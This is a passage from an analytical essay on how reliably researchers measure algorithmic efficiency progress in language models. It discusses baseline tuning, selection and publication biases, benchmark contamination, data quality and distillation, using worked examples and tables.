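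One of their checks shows how much a single setting can matter. Melis and colleagues had recommended dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising a small dataset. On much larger web text, removing dropout cut a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Based on the LSTM's fitted scaling curve, the same reduction would otherwise take about eight times the compute, although both losses are higher than those used to fit the curve. Gundlach and colleagues caught this problem but could not practically test every setting.

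The learning-rate trials used only 5% of the recommended amount of text, and the best rate for a short run may not be the best for a long one. All models used the same batch size. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that settings they did not find could significantly shrink the gaps they measured, or even change how those gaps grow with scale. They found little earlier research on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers took years to work out good ways to scale Transformers. Their exponent for the Transformer, 0.093, is within the range that another team measured with similar data. The nearest check on their LSTM result is a 2021 speech recognition study, which also found that Transformers improve faster with scale.

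If poor tuning wasted the same share of the LSTM's compute at every model size, correcting for it would barely change the yearly rate. For example, if better settings halved the compute the LSTM needed, the reconstructed gain would fall from 3,360 to 1,680 times, but the yearly rate would fall only from 2.1 to 2.0 times. It would be more serious if the wasted share grew with model size, because the LSTM's curve would then be too flat, and the long extrapolation to 2023 compute budgets would magnify the error.

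In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times to 29 times. Poor tuning could explain all of that growth only if it multiplied the LSTM's compute needs by 3.7 times as much at the top of the range as at the bottom. This seems unlikely when the learning rate was adjusted for each size, but tuning could plausibly explain part of the growth.

Tuning also changed the result for an older optimiser, SGD (stochastic gradient descent). Researchers long considered it much worse than Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, for training Transformers. In 2025 Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto found only a very small gap with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues used the settings recommended by Srećković and colleagues but found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128. Large batches let developers spread a training run over many chips,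 so AdamW may have a practical advantage that doesn't show up in FLOP counts at small batch sizes.

### A baseline that many people keep improving

The NanoGPT speedrun largely avoids weak baselines, because each record becomes the baseline for the next. If its settings are poor, anyone can fix them and claim a new record. METR counted 77 records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, or about 6.5-fold a year. But in separate analyses, Gundlach and Parker Whitfill estimated that FLOP efficiency has improved only 1.6 to 1.7 times a year since the original GPT-2.

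Most of the difference comes from the starting point. The contest began in 2024 with a reproduction of GPT-2 that lacked many improvements published since 2019, and contestants added these within months. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speed-up to ideas contestants imported unchanged, a threefold speed-up to ideas they adapted, and 1.6-fold to ideas they invented. Muon was the only new invention in the first 20 records.

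By January 2025 the record was about three minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The record then took 14 months to halve. The 31-fold figure therefore attributes gains from years of earlier research to a period of less than two years, while the lower rate spreads a similar total gain over the seven years since GPT-2.

| Measure | Total gain | Period | Gain per year |
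|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun record time | 31 times | May 2024 to March 2026 | 6.5 times |
| Speedrun record time after catching up | 2.1 times | January 2025 to March 2026 | 1.9 times |
| FLOP needed, estimated by Gundlach | about 30 times | 2019 to 2026 | 1.6 times |
| Training time on fixed hardware, estimated by Whitfill | 707 times | 2019 to 2026 | 2.6 times |

Whitfill's 707-fold figure is higher because it includes engineering that makes a chip perform more operations per second, such as lower-precision arithmetic. Gundlach estimates that such engineering contributed a factor of only about 1.1 within the speedrun, since the 2024 starting code was already fast. Measuring time instead of FLOP therefore raises the seven-year figure but explains little of the speedrun's rapid early progress.

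Once the imported ideas were in place, further progress took a lot of work. METR estimates from interviews with two prolific contributors that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of labour. Even in this heavily tested code, one of the settings had no effect for months before an AI agent noticed.

A newer track of the contest fixes the model and data, so entrants can change only the optimiser and its settings. In the results that Wen, Dang and colleagues cite, an AdamW baseline needed 5,625 steps to reach the target and a tuned Muon needed 3,325. That 1.7-fold gain is larger than any that Wen, Hall and colleagues found after tuning both optimisers. The difference is a reason to check the AdamW baseline's settings before using the figure, but it does not prove that the baseline is weak, because the models differ.

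### What uneven tuning does to the measured rate

If older methods were tuned less carefully than newer ones, multiplying published gains together overstates the total gain. Uneven tuning can also distort experiments that retrain old models. In Hernandez and Brown's experiments, for example, the newer image classifiers had a smoother learning-rate schedule than AlexNet.

Uneven tuning is less of a problem for observational estimates, which compare models as developers trained them. If poor tuning wasted half the training compute in both 2012 and 2023, the measured trend would still be correct. Tuning affects the measured rate only if its quality changes over time.

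Suppose that the typical model of 2012 wasted four times as much compute through poor settings as the typical model of 2023. That improvement adds (ln 4)/11, or 0.13 log points a year, over the eleven years. Ho and colleagues' rate of about 2.8 times a year is 1.04 log points, so subtracting better tuning would leave 0.91, or 2.5 times a year. Tuning would have had to improve more than 500-fold to bring the rate down to the speedrun's 1.6. An improvement of that size is not credible, because changing the learning rate in the GPT-3 recipe saved at most a factor of two.

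Tuning may not have improved steadily. The 2017 LSTM study had already used a large automated search, yet researchers were still using the 2020 GPT-3 recipe for small models in 2025. If recent academic models are less carefully tuned than the leading models of earlier years, the efficiency trend estimated from observational data is too low.

Uneven tuning can distort estimates over short periods much more. If the same fourfold improvement in tuning happened within two years, it would add 0.69 log points a year, enough to make unchanged methods appear to double in efficiency annually. If one company tuned its model much better than another, the difference could badly distort Scher's short trend lines.

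Correcting for weak baselines would create a problem for the scale-dependence view. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction already falls short of the gain implied by Ho and colleagues' rate. If better settings made the LSTM more efficient, the Transformer would account for less of that gain, leaving more of it unexplained.

Defenders of the measured rate can also reply that learning to tune is itself progress. If researchers find a learning rate that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, developers save as much compute as they would with a new optimiser that did the same. Forecasters count both as gains in algorithmic efficiency. On this view, uneven tuning misleads people about which inventions mattered but doesn't distort the overall trend.

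The reply is sound for measuring past progress if the compute used to search for good settings is counted. A method that saves 30% on a large training run uses more compute overall if finding its settings takes several more runs of the same size. Being easy to tune is therefore an advantage in itself. With the modified Muon, the best learning rate changed by a factor of only about 1.4 across a wide range of model sizes, compared with up to 4 for the standard version, so developers can more safely choose it using small models.

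Tuning differs from invention in a way that matters for forecasting: once a method has its best settings, more tuning won't improve it unless someone changes the method. AI systems may reach that limit quickly. The company Prime Intellect had AI agents work on the speedrun's optimiser track and found them very good at searching for settings and combining known methods. But the agents struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

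## Whether the published models and results are a fair sample

Observational estimates mostly avoid the problem of badly tuned baselines, but they depend on developers' nonrandom choices about which models to build, how large to make them, and which to publish. In a 2025 note, Whitfill showed that a correlation between the quality of a developer's methods and the size of its budget can bias the estimated rate in either direction. Selective publication and company secrecy create further problems.

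### How a link between methods and budgets biases the rate

In Ho and colleagues' 2024 equation, every model released on the same date has the same algorithmic quality. Whitfill assumes that quality grows exponentially on average, but that each developer may be above or below the average for its date. Analysts cannot see these deviations. The deviations would do little harm to the estimates if they were unrelated to compute, but developers choose their compute budgets after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

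An example with two developers and two years shows the problem. Suppose a test score rises by 10 points with each doubling of effective compute. The larger developer has four times as much compute as the smaller one. In the second year, both quadruple their compute and double the efficiency of their methods. The three right-hand columns of the table give the scores when the larger developer's methods are as efficient as the smaller one's, twice as efficient, and half as efficient.

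| Model | Compute | Equally good | Twice as good | Half as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller developer, year 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger developer, year 1 | 4 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Smaller developer, year 2 | 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Larger developer, year 2 | 16 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Estimated yearly efficiency gain | | 2 times | none | 16 times |

An analyst who sees only compute, dates and scores first estimates how compute affects scores by comparing the two developers within a year. If their methods are equally good, the developer with two more doublings of compute scores 20 points higher, so the analyst infers that each doubling adds 10 points. Each developer gains 30 points between the years. The analyst attributes 20 of those points to added compute and the other 10 to one doubling of efficiency, which is correct.

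If the larger developer's methods are twice as good, the gap within each year is 30 points. The analyst credits the whole gap to compute and so values each doubling of compute at 15 points. The extra compute in year 2 then seems to explain the whole 30-point improvement, and the analyst finds no gain from better methods. If the larger developer's methods are half as good, each doubling of compute seems to be worth only 5 points. Compute then seems to explain 10 points of the improvement, and the remaining 20 look like four doublings of efficiency, although the true gain is one doubling in all three cases.

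Whitfill's algebra extends this to any number of models. To keep it simple, Whitfill considers only the amount of training text, D, and leaves out model size and the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove:

ln L = constant − β ln D − βgt − βε

Here g is the true yearly rate of progress in log points, t is time in years, and ε is the model's unobserved deviation in quality. Suppose the typical amount of text grows by h log points a year, and a model with one log point more text than usual for its date has methods that are better by λ log points on average. Then ε is λ(ln D − ht) plus noise, and collecting terms gives:

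ln L = constant − β(1 + λ) ln D − β(g − λh)t

The analyst divides the coefficient on time by the coefficient on text:

measured rate = (g − λh) / (1 + λ)

If λ is zero, the measured rate equals the true rate, g. A positive λ makes the measured rate too low, and a λ between −1 and 0 makes it too high.

Whitfill estimated how large the bias could be by simulating models with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true rate at 0.45 log points a year, or 1.6-fold, gave each model a random deviation in quality, and ran 1,000 simulations for each strength of correlation. When the correlation between quality and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, the regression estimated a rate of only 0.165 log points, or 1.2-fold, and when it was −0.5, the estimate was 0.93, or 2.5-fold. The size of the bias depends on how much quality varies between developers, which Whitfill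 had to assume. By the formula, these results correspond to a λ of about 0.26 in either direction, so a developer with twice the usual amount of text would have methods only about 20% better or 16% worse than average.

The same formula shows roughly how far off the threefold estimate could be. Ho and colleagues' rate is about 2.8 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1-fold yearly growth for the compute of notable models. The true rate would be 4.6 times a year if developers with ten times the usual compute have methods 1.6 times as good, and 1.7 times a year if their methods are worse by the same factor.

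### Evidence on the direction of the bias

Whitfill argues that λ could be positive or negative. It would be positive if the companies with the largest datasets also have the best engineers, as they may. But a company with much better methods can release a leading model without a huge budget, while a rival with worse methods has to make up the difference with scale, and this would make λ negative.

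A reply under *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post about Erdil and Besiroglu's image-recognition estimate, gives another reason to expect a positive λ. Techniques for large models often do worse than older ones when researchers scale them down, and few people work on making small training runs efficient. Small models may therefore use worse methods for their size, which would make compute look more important than it is. The reply says that models with unusual amounts of compute for their year would help separate the two effects.

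Whitfill's one piece of numerical evidence suggests the opposite, that the regression overstates progress. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. Dividing their time coefficient by 0.37 instead reduces estimated progress in data efficiency from 0.90 to 0.10 log points a year, which is the source of the ninefold overstatement. Whitfill calls this a first pass and warns that the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons.

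There are good reasons to discount this calculation. It corrects only the coefficient on text, although Whitfill's own formula implies that the same selection also distorts the coefficient on time. Correcting both would require a λ of about −0.9 and would imply that data efficiency more than halved every year, which is not credible. The two values of β also measure different things. The experimental β describes the part of the loss that more text can remove. Ho and colleagues set the irreducible loss to zero, so their β describes the total loss, which changes much less in percentage terms. Their time coefficient is small for the same reason, and dividing it by the experimental β mixes the two scales.

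*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides a more direct check, using a larger and more recent dataset of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, excluding reasoning models. Its regression explains scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using training compute, release period and developer. The developer terms capture lasting differences in quality between developers, which Ho and colleagues' equation leaves out.

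All ten major developers got more from their compute than small developers did, by factors ranging from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Nvidia. Major developers usually have larger budgets, so this suggests a positive λ. But developers that trained larger models tended to be less efficient, although that result was not statistically significant. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. GPT-4.5, which had the highest score in the data, was inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimenting may be easier at small scale.

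In their regression, which controls for lasting differences between developers, shared methods improved 7.5-fold between the first and last release periods, about 20 months apart. That is 3.5-fold a year, close to the familiar estimate. However, nearly all of the gain came between the first and second periods, and the result changes greatly with the sample. Their coefficients for other groups of models convert to the following yearly gains.

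| Sample | Models | Gain between first and last periods | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 7.5 times | 3.5 times |
| Major developers | 122 | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 51 times | 11 times |

The gains in the second and third rows are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The last row is so high partly because extra compute appeared to help large models less than half as much as small ones, and when less of the gain is attributed to compute, more is attributed to methods. Even the full sample contains less information than its size suggests, because most of the data came from a leaderboard where 770 of the entries came from only 211 base models.

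The Rosetta Stone paper offers another clue. Ho and colleagues took their main value for compute, 0.168, from Llama models that share a training recipe, which largely avoids Whitfill's problem. Their joint fit of compute and date across all models gave only about 0.12. By Whitfill's formula, that difference implies a λ of about −0.27, enough to make a true sixfold gain look like the twentyfold gain that the joint fit found. But the Llama sample is small, and the Llama 3.1 generation alone would give a slightly positive λ.

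Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepted that the assumption of equal software quality across developers is "clearly false" and called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still defended a rate of several-fold a year on the grounds that different methods give similar results, but Whitfill thinks the same bias affects almost all observational estimates. The best reply to the ninefold claim is that two estimates based on the value of compute within model families, the sixfold one above and the 3.5-fold one from time horizons, are no lower than the original.

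### Failed ideas and lucky results

Publication can create a correlation between methods and budgets even when none exists among all the models that developers train. A small model usually gets into a paper because it does surprisingly well for its size, while a very large one can get in on scale alone. Small published models would then have better methods on average, which would make λ negative and cause the regression to overstate progress. This is plausible for a dataset built from research papers, but nobody has measured the effect because the dataset lacks the unpublished models.

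Selecting lucky results can inflate estimates that combine gains from separate ablations. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, none of which works, and random variation typically changes the measured compute requirement by 5%. The five luckiest ideas will appear to save about 10% each, and multiplying those gains gives a spurious 1.6-fold improvement. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of how random starting conditions affect image classifiers, points out that competing teams may collectively select lucky results in this way without knowing it. Gundlach and colleagues ran most of their ablations themselves, but the three factors they took from other research account for about half, in log terms, of their 76-fold small-scale total.

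Similarly, METR notes that the speedrun record shows the ideas that worked but not the ones that failed, whether they came from people or AI agents. The record times are still real, but leaving out the failures makes further progress look easier than it is.

Chance also affects benchmark records. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much of a leading score comes from a lucky match between the model and the particular questions. They repeatedly drew random subsets of a benchmark's questions, ranked the models on each subset, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for subset size, they found top scores on 14 benchmarks were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

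On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction was 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction. If these scores rose with compute as MMLU-Pro scores do in Mertens and colleagues' data, 0.9 points would correspond to about 17% more compute. An error of that size hardly matters over several years of threefold progress, but it could matter a lot when a trend line joins two models released weeks apart.

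The clearest evidence of selective reporting comes from research on using machine learning to solve fluid equations. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results. About 95% reported only positive results, and none reported only negative ones. The study also compared 76 papers that claimed to beat standard solvers on speed or computation required with 60 papers on a type of network that specialists know to be slower. Relative speed or computation appeared in 80% of the first group's abstracts and 8% of the second's. When McGreivy and Hakim retested ten of the claimed improvements against stronger baselines, all ten shrank and seven disappeared. They chose mostly well-known papers on simple problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

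Some psychology journals have removed the incentive to report positive results by promising to publish papers whatever the outcome. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a study in which 44% of these papers reported positive results, compared with 96% of standard papers.

Several recent projects have retested machine-learning papers on a large scale, with AI agents doing much of the work.

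- In Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, the best agent reproduced the chosen result for 41% of papers that had released code, data and trained models. For papers without code, the best rate was 15%.
- Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, describes a public event in which participants fully reproduced 266 of 2,226 papers. They found a false or disputed claim in 23%.
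- At the same conference, the start-up SAI retested the papers chosen for oral presentation. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, only 8 of 105 completed attempts confirmed more than 80% of a paper's claims.

These figures are weak evidence of how much the average published gain exceeds the true one. An attempt to reproduce a result may fail because files are missing or the agent is weak. The unsuccessful agents in *RECLAIM* had used on average only 29% of their computing budget when they stopped, and in an earlier effort, people reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the original code. Files are often missing. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues examined 100 papers in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* and could find code behind every result they traced for just 8 of them.

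There is little direct evidence on language-model efficiency. None of these projects retested a representative set of published efficiency gains to measure how much of each gain remained. The optimiser retests come closest, but they cover only one kind of improvement.

### Secret methods and missing models

Companies keep their best methods secret, which should make public estimates too low. This is clearly true for sums of ablations, because outsiders can't test a method they don't know about. The effect on observational rates is less obvious. If public methods are always one year behind secret ones, both improve at the same speed, and the public trend has the right slope. Secrecy lowers the measured rate only if the gap widens. For example, if the advantage of the best secret methods grew from nothing to fourfold in six years, they would have improved by an extra 0.23 log points a year,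 and a public rate of 2.8 would correspond to a true rate of 3.6.

Similarly, an estimate from open models is too low if their lag behind closed models grows, and too high if it shrinks. For example, if closed models improve threefold a year and open models go from twelve to six months behind over three years, the open models make three and a half years of progress in that time. Their measured rate is then 3.6-fold a year.

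Analysts who include closed models usually have to guess how much compute was used to train them. Mertens and colleagues took the size and training text of 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, whose figures are estimates. Their finding that frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold depends on one such estimate, for GPT-4.5. When they left out the 16 models, scaling remained the largest source of improvement at the frontier, but its contribution fell by about half.

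Compute figures can be wrong even for open models. Mertens and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 17 times Scher's figure for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a later model in the same series. They probably counted all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, although it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a fraction of them for each token. This would make DeepSeek look much less efficient than it is, and may explain why it came last among the major developers.

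Even random errors in compute estimates inflate the rate measured by a regression. A model whose compute is overestimated looks both larger and less efficient than it is, which creates a negative λ. If these errors make up a tenth of the variance in compute between models of the same date, λ is −0.1, and a true rate of 2.2 appears as 2.8. Including closed models with poorly guessed compute figures can therefore exaggerate progress, although leaving them out may miss some of it.

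The table compares the main biases. The yearly rates are illustrations based on the assumptions above, not measurements.

| Bias | Effect on the estimate | Likely size | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods go with larger budgets | Lowers | 2.8 measured, 4.6 true, if methods are 1.6 times as good at ten times the compute | Observational rates |
| Better methods go with smaller budgets | Raises | 2.8 measured, 1.7 true, if methods are worse by the same factor | Observational rates |
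| Small models get published only if efficient | Raises | Unknown | Observational rates |
| Errors in compute figures | Raises | 2.8 measured, 2.2 true, if errors are a tenth of the variance | Observational rates |
| Chance wins | Raises | About 10% per false gain in the example; little effect on long trends | Both, mainly sums of ablations |
| Weak baselines | Raises | Up to about twofold per gain for optimisers | Mainly sums of ablations |
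| Multiplying gains measured separately | Raises | 21.7 times predicted, 7.9 measured | Sums of ablations |
| Secret methods | Lowers sums; lowers rates if the gap widens | 2.8 measured, 3.6 true, if the gap grows fourfold in six years | Both |
| Open models lag behind closed ones | Lowers if the lag grows, raises if it shrinks | 3.6 measured, 3 true, if the lag halves from a year over three years | Observational rates |

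A forecaster should not apply the first four corrections one after another. All of them act through λ, so an estimate of λ from published models already includes their combined effect.

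## Whether the benchmark measures better algorithms or better-matched data

The measured rate of efficiency progress depends on what the test contains, so even a complete and unbiased sample of models would not give a single rate. Training on school-style questions and answers can greatly improve a model's exam scores while barely changing its loss on Wikipedia articles. The threefold estimate comes from loss on a few fixed texts, while most of the higher estimates come from exam-style benchmarks.

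### How much the choice of test can change the rate

Prices show the problem clearly because they are available for many models and tests. In 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI chose several performance levels on each of six benchmarks. For each level, they found the models that reached it at a lower price per token than any earlier model had, then fitted a line to the logarithm of price. The price of reaching a given level fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

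The following rates, worked out from their fitted prices, all concern the price of matching the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

| Test | What it measures | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 16 times |
| HumanEval | Programming | 37 times |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 42 times |
| Chatbot Arena | Which chatbot's answers people prefer | 76 times |

The starting model and date are the same in every row, yet the rates differ almost fivefold. The performance level can affect the rate even more. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of matching GPT-4o, a later model, fell about 900-fold a year. That trend is based on only four models released over seven months of 2024, during which the price dropped from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens.

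Much of the fall in prices did not come from better algorithms. The price of GPT-3 dropped from $60 to $20 in September 2022, and the analysis counts this as progress although the model was the same. Hardware also became cheaper, and profit margins may have shrunk, although Cottier and colleagues found no clear evidence of that. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of what companies charge for AI models, found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence. The first open model to reach a given score can therefore cut the price tenfold without being any more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted their own price data for hardware and competition, and the remaining fall was about threefold a year.

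Training data may explain part of the rest. Nine of the 21 trend lines end with Phi-4, a small Microsoft model from a series known for its synthetic, textbook-style training text. All nine are for tests of science, mathematics or programming, the subjects that such text suits best.

### Changing the data and the training method separately

Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets in their ablations, but they cite a September 2026 experiment that did. The experiment used one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and cover the network design, the optimiser and settings such as the learning-rate schedule. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its makers filtered it with a classifier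 trained to predict which text improves a model.

The researchers trained combinations of recipes and datasets from scratch at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the best split between model size and training text. They compared the results on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because loss on any fixed text would favour models trained on similar material.

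At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved efficiency more than three times as much as newer recipes did.

| Change between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

The combined gain is much smaller than 44, the product of the 12.0-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from the recipe. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the new recipe gives a 3.7-fold gain on the old data but only 1.25-fold on the new data, while the new data gives a 12.0-fold gain with the old recipe and fourfold with the new one. Data contributes more whichever change comes first, but its share depends on the order. The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each recipe and dataset explains 88% of the variation in test scores.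 But effects that add in test scores need not multiply in compute, and that check used only one training run per combination.

Two results show how much the measured gains depend on the test. The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, an older dataset. The Pile combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, and the researchers suspect that little of this helps with questions in ordinary English. They also expect its larger size to give it an advantage in bigger training runs. Even at this scale, the Pile might have counted as progress on a test of programming or law. The second result is that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below the older GPT-2 recipe on OLMES but had a lower loss on held-out educational web text. Both results are less certain than the others because the researchers had to extrapolate to calculate the gains.

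The researchers did limited tuning, mostly of the learning rate. They tested it at five combinations of model size and amount of training text, then fitted a rule to set it for the rest. For OLMo 2, they used the rates its developers had published for small models. They confirmed at one budget that the chosen rates were at or near the best, but they still think their error bars understate the uncertainty in the gain from recipes.

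They give several reasons why their combined rate of 1.57 is so far below threefold:

- Some improvements may help only in larger models or with longer texts.
- All the models used the same tokeniser, so better ways of splitting text could not count.
- Changes that make a model cheaper to run do not reduce training compute.
- One recipe and one dataset may not represent the best of each year.
- The threefold estimate measures loss, while OLMES measures answers to questions, and harder tests of coding or problem-solving might give very different results.

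They also left out synthetic data and text newly written by experts. They argue that much research on recipes was never meant to save compute, but instead stopped large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that small runs cannot show.

The 1.24-fold rate for recipes is close to the 30% a year that Gundlach and colleagues' ablations imply, and well below the NanoGPT speedrun's 1.6-fold.

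### Whether better data helps large models as much

A small model can learn only a little, so removing poor text from its training data helps it a lot. A large model can learn from a wider range of text, and strict filtering may leave so little that the developer has to repeat it many times. The researchers note that the 12-fold gain could therefore shrink at larger scale. *InfoLaw* (2026) studied how to mix text of different quality and reached a similar result. Under its fitted formula, the highest-quality text is best for small models and small training budgets, and more varied text is best for large ones.

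Larger experiments do not settle how much the gain shrinks. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, ten to a thousand times the compute of the 2026 experiment. Most older web datasets were within threefold of one another in efficiency, but the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. The best filtering may therefore still give a similar gain at this scale.

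In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of scale directly. They made 23 versions of a web dataset by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it. They then trained more than 2,000 models with between 100 million and 8 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law to each version. Data quality changed the scaling law's exponents as well as its constants, which made the advantage of one dataset over another grow or shrink with compute. The scaling curves often crossed, so the best dataset in a small experiment can be the wrong choice for a large run.

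Describing the benefit of better data with a single multiplier, such as the factor of 3 in Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale total, is risky because the benefit may change with scale. If it does, data could explain more or less of the gain missing from their 2023 reconstruction than that factor suggests.

Ardalani and colleagues report that removing exact duplicates, which left 83% of the text, made training 100 times as efficient, and that also removing near-duplicates raised the gain to 300-fold. These figures come from fitted curves that extend far beyond the experiments, and the curve for the text with duplicates looks wrong. Its published constants give a loss of about 6 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. In Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, models with only 3.6 million parameters reached a lower loss of 5.3. The texts differ, but probably not enough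 to explain why the much larger model would do worse. The finding that rankings change with scale is more believable than the size of these gains.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) points out that standard scaling laws assume a developer can always find fresh text, although compute grows exponentially and good text is finite. Its scaling law separates training runs limited by compute from those limited by data or model size. When data is the limit, a method that learns more from each token is valuable even if it uses more compute, but a measure based only on compute would count it as a loss of efficiency.

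### Training aimed at the test

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on the stronger argument that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is data progress. In this account, few algorithmic changes since about 2022 have mattered much, except those that made reasoning training work. Meanwhile, developers replaced raw web pages with text, exercises and expert answers chosen to teach the skills that benchmarks test. The main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. This example only partly supports the argument, because some of Qwen3's advantage comes from training on more text, which takes more compute.

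Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested a version of this argument on 56 open models that had not yet been post-trained. With the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than earlier ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions. The older models improved much more, and both gaps shrank to half a point, too small to distinguish from zero.

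They also created the gap artificially. One pass of training on the practice material raised the older models' scores by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The mathematics material contained about 200 million tokens, equal to 0.01% of the training text for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens.

This effect can greatly inflate an efficiency estimate. Before practice, the older models needed about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of pretraining to beat random guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice examples, they needed 5.6 × 10²⁰. An analyst who measured progress by the compute needed to beat guessing would record a 23-fold gain, although the pretraining methods had not changed.

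The newer models had probably not just memorised the answers. Much of their apparent gain in knowledge was skill at answering multiple-choice questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, models usually assign a probability to each possible answer, and the newer models had almost no advantage in that format. When the team listed the same answers as options to choose from, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Conversely, their lead on MMLU nearly disappeared without the multiple-choice format.

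On a plot of the best score available at each level of compute, the area gained by newer models was about six times smaller after the adjustment. That area combines test scores with a range of compute budgets, so the efficiency rate was not necessarily six times too high. The comparison also gives newer models too little credit for being cheaper to run. Their developers tended to train small models for longer than is best for training compute alone, in order to save money when running them. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matched Llama 2 70B with similar pretraining compute, although it is almost nine times smaller.

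*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) finds that the adjustment's results on reasoning tasks depend heavily on which practice material researchers choose. Even the official training material for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, mainly teaches reading comprehension.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, reports more direct leaks, in which some base models can reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. It also cites a test in which models scored well on familiar programming tasks but much worse after small changes to the requirements or starting code. Combining many benchmarks into an index doesn't remove this bias if developers prepare for most of them.

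*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) ranks models by how well they compress newly published text, which is harder for developers to prepare for. Compression is closely related to loss, since a model that predicts text better can store it in fewer bits. The paper acknowledges that new pages can repeat old material, so recent publication does not guarantee a clean test. It also cites evidence that models which compress text better tend to score higher on knowledge, code and mathematics. But compression tests cannot replace benchmarks for measuring post-training, which often teaches a model to carry out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

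Whether training on targeted data should count as progress depends on the skill it targets. A developer who wants a model that solves school mathematics problems can get it more cheaply by training on such problems, but skill at choosing between four listed answers is worth much less. Takeoff models are concerned with skill at AI research, so a rate of progress measured on exam questions applies only if the same spending would improve research skills just as quickly.

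### Compute spent on another model

A model's training compute can understate the compute needed to create it if another model produced some of its training data. This happens in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another's predictions. DistilBERT, which the company Hugging Face released in 2019, has 40% fewer parameters than BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and kept about 97% of its performance on a set of language tests. It learned from BERT's predictions as well as from the text itself. A database that lists only DistilBERT's own training compute therefore leaves out the compute used to train BERT and to produce those predictions.

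The missing prediction step, running BERT on the training text, would alone add roughly 56% to the compute of DistilBERT's own training. Running a model on a token takes about a third as much compute per parameter as training it on that token, and BERT has about 110 million parameters to DistilBERT's 66 million.

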